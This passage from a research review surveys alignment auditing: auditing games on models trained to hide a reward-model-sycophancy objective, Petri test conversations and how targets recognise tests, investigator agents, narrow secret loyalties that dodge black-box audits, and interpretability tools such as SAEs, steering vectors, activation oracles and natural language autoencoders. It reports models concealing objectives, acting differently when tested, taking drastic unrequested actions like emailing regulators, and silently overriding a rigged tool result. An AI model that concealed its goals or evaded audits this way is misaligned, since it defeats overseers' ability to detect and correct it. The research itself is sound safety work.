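All three teams with weights and data submitted a correct answer. The fourth failed despite extensive efforts, and Anthropic considers its lack of training data the main reason. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the fourth team also lacked the weights and consisted of different people. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance of it being this team. SAEs were not necessary for success, because one of the successful teams had none.

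In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which human teams looked for models trained to deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access was not enough in that game either.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from just four teams. It also points out that the game was unrealistic in an important way, because a developer whose model has gone wrong cannot expect to find a handful of training documents that explain exactly what happened. A model that acquired an objective through reinforcement learning might have no such documents. So for three of the four teams, the game was largely a test of how well they could search data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that agents later played the game too, and that a single agent won 13% of the time.

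### Testing the techniques with the answer known

After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight auditing techniques on the same model, this time knowing its hidden objective. They could therefore measure how often each technique revealed the objective and examine why it worked.

One group of techniques has the model write as someone other than the assistant. A chatbot is trained in what to say as the assistant, but it can also write the user's side of the conversation. Anthropic's model had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant. When the researchers had it write the user's messages as well, it sometimes produced a question that revealed the real motive, though only 1.2% of samples revealed anything about the biases. Having the model continue a third-person account of the assistant's strange behaviour worked better, at 11.4%.

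Even these low rates may overstate how well this kind of questioning would work on other models. This model had been trained on many documents stating outright that language models exploit reward-model biases, so its training data already described its motive. When the researchers let it write freely with no prompt, 2.4% of the texts revealed information about the biases, a higher rate than with the imaginary user. A model that had developed the same objective by accident might never have been trained on a description of it, and could be much harder to question in this way.

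The researchers also re-examined the 90-minute win and found that semantic search could find the incriminating documents just as well as the SAE. Semantic search ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query, and it does not involve the target model. The researchers used the same sentence the team had used, about an AI with concerning behaviours. That sentence is close in meaning to the documents the team was looking for. The win therefore does not show that the SAE extracted information that the model had but did not reveal, as it first seemed to.

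SAEs did better than semantic search when the auditor had only an odd behaviour to start from, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data with that recipe brings up more recipes. But the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include features for reward-model biases as well as for food and cooking. The researchers could also turn the bias features off and on and see the chocolate disappear and return. This gives evidence about the cause of the behaviour, which semantic search cannot provide.

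This result is also limited because Anthropic had trained its SAE on data that included the synthetic documents, which gave the SAE a good chance of learning a feature for these particular biases. The researchers also already knew which features would matter. Anthropic concluded that the study did not show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

### The open replication

Outsiders could not examine Anthropic's model, because the company does not publish Claude's weights. In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, released a replication that anyone can download. They built it on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and also released the data they used to train it.

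The synthetic documents are the same, but the rest of the training differs. The original used fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning, which is complicated to run. The replication uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each prompt, the researchers had the model write six answers. Four came with instructions to maximise the reward model's score, and two without. An automatic classifier then worked out

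reward = number of biases that were relevant to the answer and that the answer exploited

The researchers used the two highest-scoring answers as the better answers in the pairs and the two lowest-scoring as the worse ones. They again held out five biases, removing every example where one of them was relevant.

After this training, the model exploited the held-out biases more often, as Anthropic's had. But when the researchers fine-tuned a copy on the high-scoring answers alone, it exploited the trained biases more often and the held-out ones less often than before. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias was relevant and the answer did not use it. Plain fine-tuning would then have taught the model not to exploit that bias. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so it would not teach this when neither answer uses the bias. If they are right,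 a small flaw in the data can determine whether a model appears to have a general objective or a set of habits.

The other evidence for a general objective is also weaker in the replication. When the prompt described new preferences, the Llama model followed those of reward models only slightly more often than those of people, and the difference could be due to chance. Someone testing an auditing tool on the replication can be confident that the model exploits the biases, but less confident than with the original that it is pursuing a high score.

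The last part of training made the model better at concealing its objective. Claude devised ways to get the model to reveal the objective and tried them in conversation. The researchers then paired replies that revealed it with replies that concealed it, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to favour concealment. Afterwards, almost none of Claude's attempts succeeded, even when Claude could prefill the model's answers or had a list of the biases.

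That failure alone would be weak evidence, since Claude had used the same procedure to train the model. But two methods the training had not covered, having the model write the user's messages and having it continue a third-person account, now failed as well. Before the last part of training, the model continued an account of the chocolate recipes by discussing flaws in reward models, but afterwards it wrote that the system was trying to please its users.

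The researchers also tried an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the original Llama model. Its training data did not include the synthetic documents, which removes one of the doubts about Anthropic's result. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's reply was also active on the synthetic documents and when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places or recommended a film.

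An auditor might still have overlooked the feature, because in the original Llama model it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and only sometimes to machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the biases when they noticed its importance. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

Other researchers have since adopted the model as a test. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for example, uses it as the main benchmark. However, a language model trained after the release may have had descriptions of the 52 biases in its training data, much as Claude had descriptions of the Mary-and-John circuit in its own, and could recognise the test.

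*Introspection Adapters* (2026) shows that a model can report some of its behaviours without reporting the objective behind them. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained on other models with known behaviours, that makes a model report what it has learned to do. With the adapter added, the replication answered 100 general questions about itself. Its answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had never been directly trained to show, but never mentioned the aim of scoring well with reward models.

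## Tools that question the model from outside

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, and continues from where the text ends. A black-box tool can change both the text and the point where the target model starts writing.

### Five ways to draw out an answer

Suppose a target model secretly favours an airline called Norvane. The simplest tool is a direct question, such as "Do you prefer any airline?", and sometimes this is enough to reveal the preference. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed to their planted behaviours until further training taught them not to.

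A longer conversation can reveal a behaviour that the target doesn't disclose when asked. The agent writes the user's messages and can write a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. It might play a traveller who has already chosen an airline other than Norvane, then mention over several messages that the chosen flight is cheaper and has better reviews. If the target keeps recommending Norvane, the agent has evidence that a single question might not have produced.

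A prefill lets the agent write the start of the target's answer. When the request is for a flight to Rome, for example, the agent can make the answer begin with "I'd suggest Norvane, and the real reason is". Models tend to continue a text consistently with what is already there, so the target may finish a sentence it would not have started on its own. It may also make up the ending, so the agent has to check the result another way.

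The agent can also end the text with the marker that opens the user's turn and let the target write the user's next message. After a conversation about flights, the target might write "Why do you always pick Norvane?" This can reveal the objective if the target learned to conceal it only when writing as the assistant, as Anthropic's reward-model sycophant did.

In raw text completion, the agent supplies the opening of a document with no user or assistant turns, for instance "Our review of the travel assistant found that its recommendations", and the target continues it much as a base model would. Because this format doesn't prompt the target to behave as an assistant, it may write things it would withhold in a chat.

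A single continuation is weak evidence, and the agent has to think of good openings. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built versions of prefilling, user-turn writing and text completion in which a second language model writes many different openings, runs the target on all of them, and returns each opening with its result. The agent can guide the second model with a hint such as "travel". With these versions, the agent found the planted behaviour in 52–58% of runs, compared with about 35% when it wrote the openings itself.

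### Petri: test conversations in bulk

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source agent that runs many test conversations at once. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of something to test, such as a situation in which the target model comes across evidence of fraud while working as an office assistant.

A language model called the auditor then plans the scenario and plays every part except the target's. It writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and invents tools for the target to use. When the target opens its email, the auditor makes up the emails. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. It can also write the start of the target's reply, called a prefill, and have the target continue from there.

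When the conversation ends, another model, the judge, scores the transcript. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in scales, including one for unprompted flattery and one for signs that the target knows it is being tested. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each scale and cites the messages that justify the score. Researchers can then read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

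Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, just below GPT-5's. These scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because a different set of seeds would produce different numbers.

Petri also lets researchers change one detail of a scenario and run it again. Some target models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional company they worked for. They tried less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders were not involved. But some models also tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than a consistent aim of preventing harm. A researcher who had read only the fraud transcripts could easily have concluded that the models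 had that aim.

Petri explores the scenarios described in its seed instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the default seeds mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, so an auditor that relied on them would have little reason to ask about flights.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls the test.

### When the target recognises the test

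A scenario improvised by a language model can look artificial, which makes it easier for the target to recognise the test and adjust its behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates clues that come from poor simulation, such as contradictory tool results or an absurdly convenient chance to misbehave, from clues in the situation itself, such as an assistant having unusual authority and conflicting goals. Removing the situational clues would often remove what the seed was meant to test.

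Petri 2.0 is designed to reduce the clues that come from poor simulation. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The researchers also added more concrete detail to the seeds, which left the auditor less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together lowered the rate of test recognition by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone lowered it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

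As a side effect, the changes made chances to misbehave appear later and among more mundane material, and some targets did not detect them. A target may therefore score better on such a test only because it missed these chances.

Anthropic developed these changes by looking for suspicion that targets put into words, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore measured realism in another way. They showed a judge model an audit transcript beside a transcript of real use and asked which was the test:

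realism win rate = pairs in which the judge takes the audit for the real conversation / all pairs

A rate of 50% would mean the judge could do no better than guess. Ordinary Petri audits scored 4.6% on programming tasks with an impossible test, which the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could pass only by cheating. When the auditor could copy from real system prompts, tool descriptions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%. The target cheated about as often as before.

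Real materials helped much less when the stakes were high. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero until the seed was rewritten, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge also treated real conversations as suspect when users had asked for something harmful. An audit of a dangerous situation may therefore look like a test no matter how good the simulation is.

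Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used the target itself to improve the simulation. In their method, critique refinement, a copy of the target reads each of the auditor's draft actions and comments on what makes it look like a test. The auditor revises the draft, and a copy of the target picks the most convincing version. The win rates rose for all four targets but stayed well below 50%:

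| Target | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Their other method, DISH, runs the target inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. On a separate set of programming seeds, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Using both methods raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%.

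These low rates probably overstate how often a target recognises a test. The judge can compare the audit with a real transcript and knows that one of the two is an audit, whereas a target mid-conversation has neither advantage. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat targets' unprompted expressions of suspicion as a lower bound on their awareness, and the ability to pick out the audit when asked as closer to an upper bound.

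Making the audits more realistic also raised the scores for concerning behaviour of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lowered GPT-5.5's. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The more realistic audits never combined those conditions. Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests but went along with some that arose gradually in routine work, often after its reasoning had identified the problem. An artificial test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

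Critique refinement takes a lot of computing. When the researchers used a similar amount on longer audits with many branches, the auditor found more concerning behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. They think the longer audits are better for finding misbehaviour in current models, which rarely seem to adapt their behaviour to tests. Critique refinement also relies on the target's cooperation, since a copy of the target could deliberately approve unrealistic drafts, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

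An auditor can also avoid an artificial opening by starting from a real session. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor takes over a harmless programming session and continues it for several turns.

### Training an investigator to find the prompt

Petri's auditor is a general-purpose language model following instructions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has instead trained models to investigate other models. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator model to take a description of an output and write a single prompt that would make the target model produce that output.

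In the simplest case, the description is an exact piece of text, y. The investigator writes a prompt x with probability p_θ(x | y), where θ stands for the investigator's weights. The target then produces y with probability p_m(y | x). Training maximises

L = E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ H(p_θ) − β₂ H(p_θ, p_m)

E is an average over many texts and prompts, so E[log p_m(y | x)] is high when the investigator's prompts x make the target likely to produce the text y. Optimizing this term alone would lead the investigator to write "Repeat after me" followed by y, which elicits the text but reveals little about the target.

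The entropy H(p_θ) is higher when the investigator uses a wider variety of prompts. To get "over the lazy dog", for instance, it could also write "The quick brown fox jumps" and let the target finish the sentence. The cross-entropy H(p_θ, p_m) is the average of −log p_m(x), which is large when the prompt is unlikely text. Subtracting it keeps the prompts close to natural language, whereas earlier automated searches often produced gibberish that no user would type. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and naturalness count.

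The researchers first record the target's answers to ordinary prompts and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. The investigator then writes several prompts for each desired text, and the researchers use direct preference optimization to train it to favour those that make the text more likely. In later rounds, they penalise prompts like those from earlier rounds. With this penalty, the investigator tries other approaches, such as opening with a list of topics that leads naturally to the desired text.

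For broader behaviours, the researchers replace the exact text with a question and the answer they are looking for. For example, the question might be why veins appear blue, and the answer a common misconception about deoxygenated blood. Another model checks whether the target's response gives that answer. The investigators got Llama 3.1 8B to state such falsehoods 85% of the time, and to show strange behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual more than 80% of the time. On part of a standard set of harmful requests, they succeeded 100% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B.

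Training an investigator to find rare behaviours is harder. If the target shows a behaviour once in a million answers, almost every prompt gets no reward and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes how Transluce solves this by using a second model to calculate a lower bound on how likely the target is to show the behaviour. A prompt that raises the chance from one in a million to one in ten thousand can then get a better score, even though a few sampled answers would show no difference. An investigator trained this way wrote a message from a depressed user to which a Qwen model replied by encouraging self-harm. Schwettmann points out that finding such a prompt does not show how often real users write anything like it.

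Transluce has since applied automated search on a large scale. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogue more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, which they found using both black-box and white-box methods. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some patterns appear in 1% of the answers to a given prompt, and others in nearly all.

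The search also exploited mistakes in the scoring. An early version of the detection rules counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Over several rounds, people labelled the search's results, and a language model revised the rules to match their labels.

The researchers do not yet have a good explanation for the Russian reply, and nothing suggests that an objective caused it. Like the belief-changing experiment on o3, these methods require someone to guess what to look for first.

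### A loyalty that rarely shows

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied how much an auditor has to guess. They trained three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views and wanted to act on them in that politician's favour.

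In test conversations that met these conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it at most 2.5% of the time when the user was not extreme, and at most 1% when the conversation was about a different politician. This flaw is narrower than a general aim of helping the politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five fixed techniques: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled private notes, raw text completion, and letting the model write the user's turns. Each technique produced 30 responses per model. They also ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level.

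| Level | What the auditor knows | Fixed techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the conditions that activate the loyalty | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | Scores close to those of untrained models |
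| 5 | Both the conditions and the name | 18% for the 7-billion model | Loyalty appeared in 40–50% of audits |

The 17% at level 4 was five of 30 responses to direct questions, all from the 7-billion-parameter model. Prefilling private notes, which had sometimes worked on Anthropic's sycophantic model, revealed nothing at any of the first four levels.

Some apparent confessions were false. A model pressed to admit a loyalty may invent one, or name the right politician with the wrong conditions. Across all the models in the study, an automatic judge flagged 106 responses as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers accepted only 71 after reading them.

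Even at level 5, the Petri results are hard to interpret. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave responses that looked loyal in 70% of audits before training and 40% after. A small model may go along with an extreme user without any loyalty to the politician.

To check for this, Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The model scored higher for the real politician on three of the four Petri scales they used. With the fixed techniques, the rate was 18% for the real politician and 4–8% for the others. An auditor could in principle run such comparisons without knowing the answer, but testing 50 possible politicians under 20 possible conditions, with 20 audits of each pair, would take 20,000 audits.

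Reading the training data was far more productive, as it had been for Anthropic's human teams. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. Even when only about 3% of the data was planted, one of the three conversations rated most concerning was a planted one, which would be enough to start an investigation. An auditor with only black-box access would not have this data.

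The samples were small. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test conversations, so some of the low detection rates may be because the models had learned the behaviour imperfectly. Lamerton and Roger tried only black-box tools, and they suggest that white-box tools may do better because simple probes have detected planted triggers in other models.

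## Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity

Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits failed unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. White-box tools offer another way to search. If a target model secretly favours the airline Norvane, its activations may reflect that preference even when its answers do not. To use the activations, an agent needs a tool that either translates them into words or changes them so that the agent can observe the effect.

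Let h be the activation vector, the list of numbers that the target computes at one layer for one token. Most of the tools below start from h.

### Sparse autoencoders

In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites h in two steps, with an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list, f, with one number for each feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features to produce ĥ, an approximate copy of h. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

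‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as features become more active, so training leaves most of them at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

The list f is longer than h because a model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards features that people can understand. A person or a language model labels the features afterwards from the passages that activate them most, as GPT-4 did for neurons, and the labels can be wrong in the same way.

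An agent with an SAE typically sends the target a prompt, picks a token, and gets back the features most active at that token, with their labels and some example passages. When the target recommends Norvane, the list might include features for air travel and for advertising. The agent can then look for other prompts that activate the advertising feature.

An SAE can only reveal concepts for which it has learned a feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one on generic text and gave it to agents investigating Anthropic's reward-model sycophant. The agents found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that reward models have biases. The SAE did not reliably help them find the objective. Earlier agents had succeeded with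 an SAE whose training data included the synthetic documents about those biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model could not count on having such documents.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes the target's activations instead of describing them. The agent writes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, runs the target on both, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average h on prompts with the property − average h on prompts without it

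While the target writes its answer, the tool replaces h with h + αv at each token. A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α weakens it. The direction v comes from the same subtraction that gives a simple probe, but steering uses it to change the property rather than detect it. If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the target writes nonsense.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers built steering vectors from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. Subtracting the vectors from the model's internal activity made it less likely to mention that it might be in a test. An auditor can use this method to check whether a model that behaves well in a test behaves differently with the vectors subtracted.

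However, the agent has to know what to contrast before it can build the vector. For Norvane, it could compare prompts about airlines with prompts about hotels, but only if it already suspected that airlines mattered.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the target. The prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each activation vector, and a question in plain English. At each placeholder, the tool adds the target's vector v to the vector h that the oracle has computed there:

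h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Rescaling v to the length of h lets the oracle accept vectors from any layer.

The oracle was trained on three kinds of data. In the first, the target had a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about the target's behaviour. The second consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third and largest, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the point where the activations came from, a task that needs no human labels. A million examples were enough, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one graphics processor.

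Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that conceal information. One group had learned to play Taboo, giving hints for a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, the prompt contained an encoded instruction that the target followed without disclosing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method, but black-box prompting did better than both. The oracle was best or tied for best on three of four tasks, although its training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

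An oracle can also give a correct answer that tells an auditor nothing new. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that text, which the auditor could have read directly. This problem does not affect the Taboo result, because the secret word does not appear in the text.

The oracle may also draw conclusions that the target has not drawn. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle might make the inference itself and attribute it to the target.

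The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question raised or lowered scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a target's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation involving memorable brand names. An agent that asks an oracle "Which airline is this model loyal to?" will probably get the name of an airline, even if the model isn't loyal to any.

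### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation vector in English without being asked a question. Like an SAE, it compresses h and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a written description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make it from two modified copies of the target. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, z, of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average error

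L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, as the encoder and decoder of an SAE do. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and earns more for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover h more accurately.

This objective does not require z to be readable, and some early runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the verbaliser for moving far from that style. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

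FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

#### Use in audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An auditor with an oracle would have had to think to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

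In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. A separate method, which traces the influence of individual features, gave the same result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

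NLAs also gave evidence that Claude suspects it is being tested more often than its outputs indicate. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such signs on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they used the steering vectors. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that tracked artificial wording or benchmark format would have moved in the same way. The checks therefore show that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it believes it is being tested.

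#### The hidden-objective game without the training data

The human teams that identified Anthropic's reward-model sycophant relied on finding the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the hidden objective without those documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it lacked knowledge of the published auditing game, and they trained an NLA on generic text. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA found the objective in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

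In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and applied the NLA to the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions identified the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, but did not help them find significantly more of the 52 behaviours.

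This result calls for caution because the verbaliser started as a copy of the sycophant, which had already been trained on the synthetic documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from memory of those documents rather than from the activation vector it was given. Any auditor with the target's weights could use the same advantage, but it would disappear if the objective had arisen without such documents.

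The researchers also chose a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model biases there. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

The researchers thought the earlier scoring rules gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they revised them to give more. They applied the new rules to every run, but the change could mainly benefit agents with white-box tools. The investigator and scaffold also differed from those of the 2025 agent that won 13% of its games, so the similar figures do not mean the two did equally well.

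Searching the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, worked well, and the NLA added nothing. Agents did worse when they had all the training data, because they expected the problem to lie in the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

#### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and a statement that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check them by another method.

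NLAs are also slow. Each activation vector takes up to about 500 tokens to describe, so an agent cannot cover a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens and has to choose which parts to examine.

### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld's central argument is that a description can identify an activation vector without correctly explaining what the vector does, and that an NLA's training rewards only identification. For example, if an NLA produces the description "a recommendation of Norvane, made out of loyalty to the airline", the first half might be enough for the reconstructor to recover most of the activation vector. The second half could then be false and barely affect the score.

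The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions of its internal activity at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote a description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of even numbers made the model more likely to answer with an odd number. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, it seems to have changed something the model used to choose its answer.

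Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words point to activations that affect the output. But they argue that the activation might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because steering would have the same effect in each case. The difference matters to an auditor because only the belief would be evidence that the model is pursuing reward.

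A description can identify an activation vector without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same vectors more accurately than the system did.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth about every activation. Verbalisers and reconstructors that trained together developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. That test would catch a code based on word choice or order, but it would miss false statements with an agreed private meaning, because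 these would survive translation.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the most practical tests, in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged when a book was written, or a writer's age or native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and was more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. For an investigator that capable, the descriptions may add little on questions the text can answer.

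In a harder test, a judge had to work out from the NLA description why the model had made a mistake. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, then a final one with a wrong answer marked. The researchers could tell whether the mark had caused an error by removing it and seeing whether the answer changed. Bazzani and Mossing found that none of the improvements they tried helped much with this test, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. That would be a serious limit, because attributing an objective to a model means predicting what it would do in those circumstances.

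Their improvements did help elsewhere. They gave the verbaliser the activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. In a short final stage of training, a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When this stage lasted longer, the descriptions became vague.

To save time, the researchers also averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. Averaging made a Taboo word harder to find, because the word was most visible at a single point. But it made it easier to detect that a model had invented a result, because the signs were spread over the whole passage.

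After the first 100 training steps, the NLAs kept getting better at reconstruction but became worse at revealing which methods the model used on mathematics problems and when a text was written. One would expect this if reconstruction rewards something other than explanation.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When fine-tuning has planted an objective, an auditor who has the model from before and after can look at what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtract one model's activations from the other's on the same text:

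δ = h_after − h_before

The Activation Difference Lens is a set of methods that starts with δ, the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The researchers average δ over 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, separately for each of the first five tokens. Averaging removes what is particular to each passage and leaves what fine-tuning has changed everywhere. They then convert the average into a list of related words, and also add it to the model's activations to steer its output. When they steered a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice this way and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

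An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and the steered answers, and could also send five prompts to both models. Across 33 fine-tuned models, it identified the broad objective in 91% of cases, and in 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

"Broad objective" was a lenient standard. For a model trained on bad medical advice, an agent only had to name medicine as the subject. The agent with the differences gave a detailed and largely correct account of only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the black-box agent.

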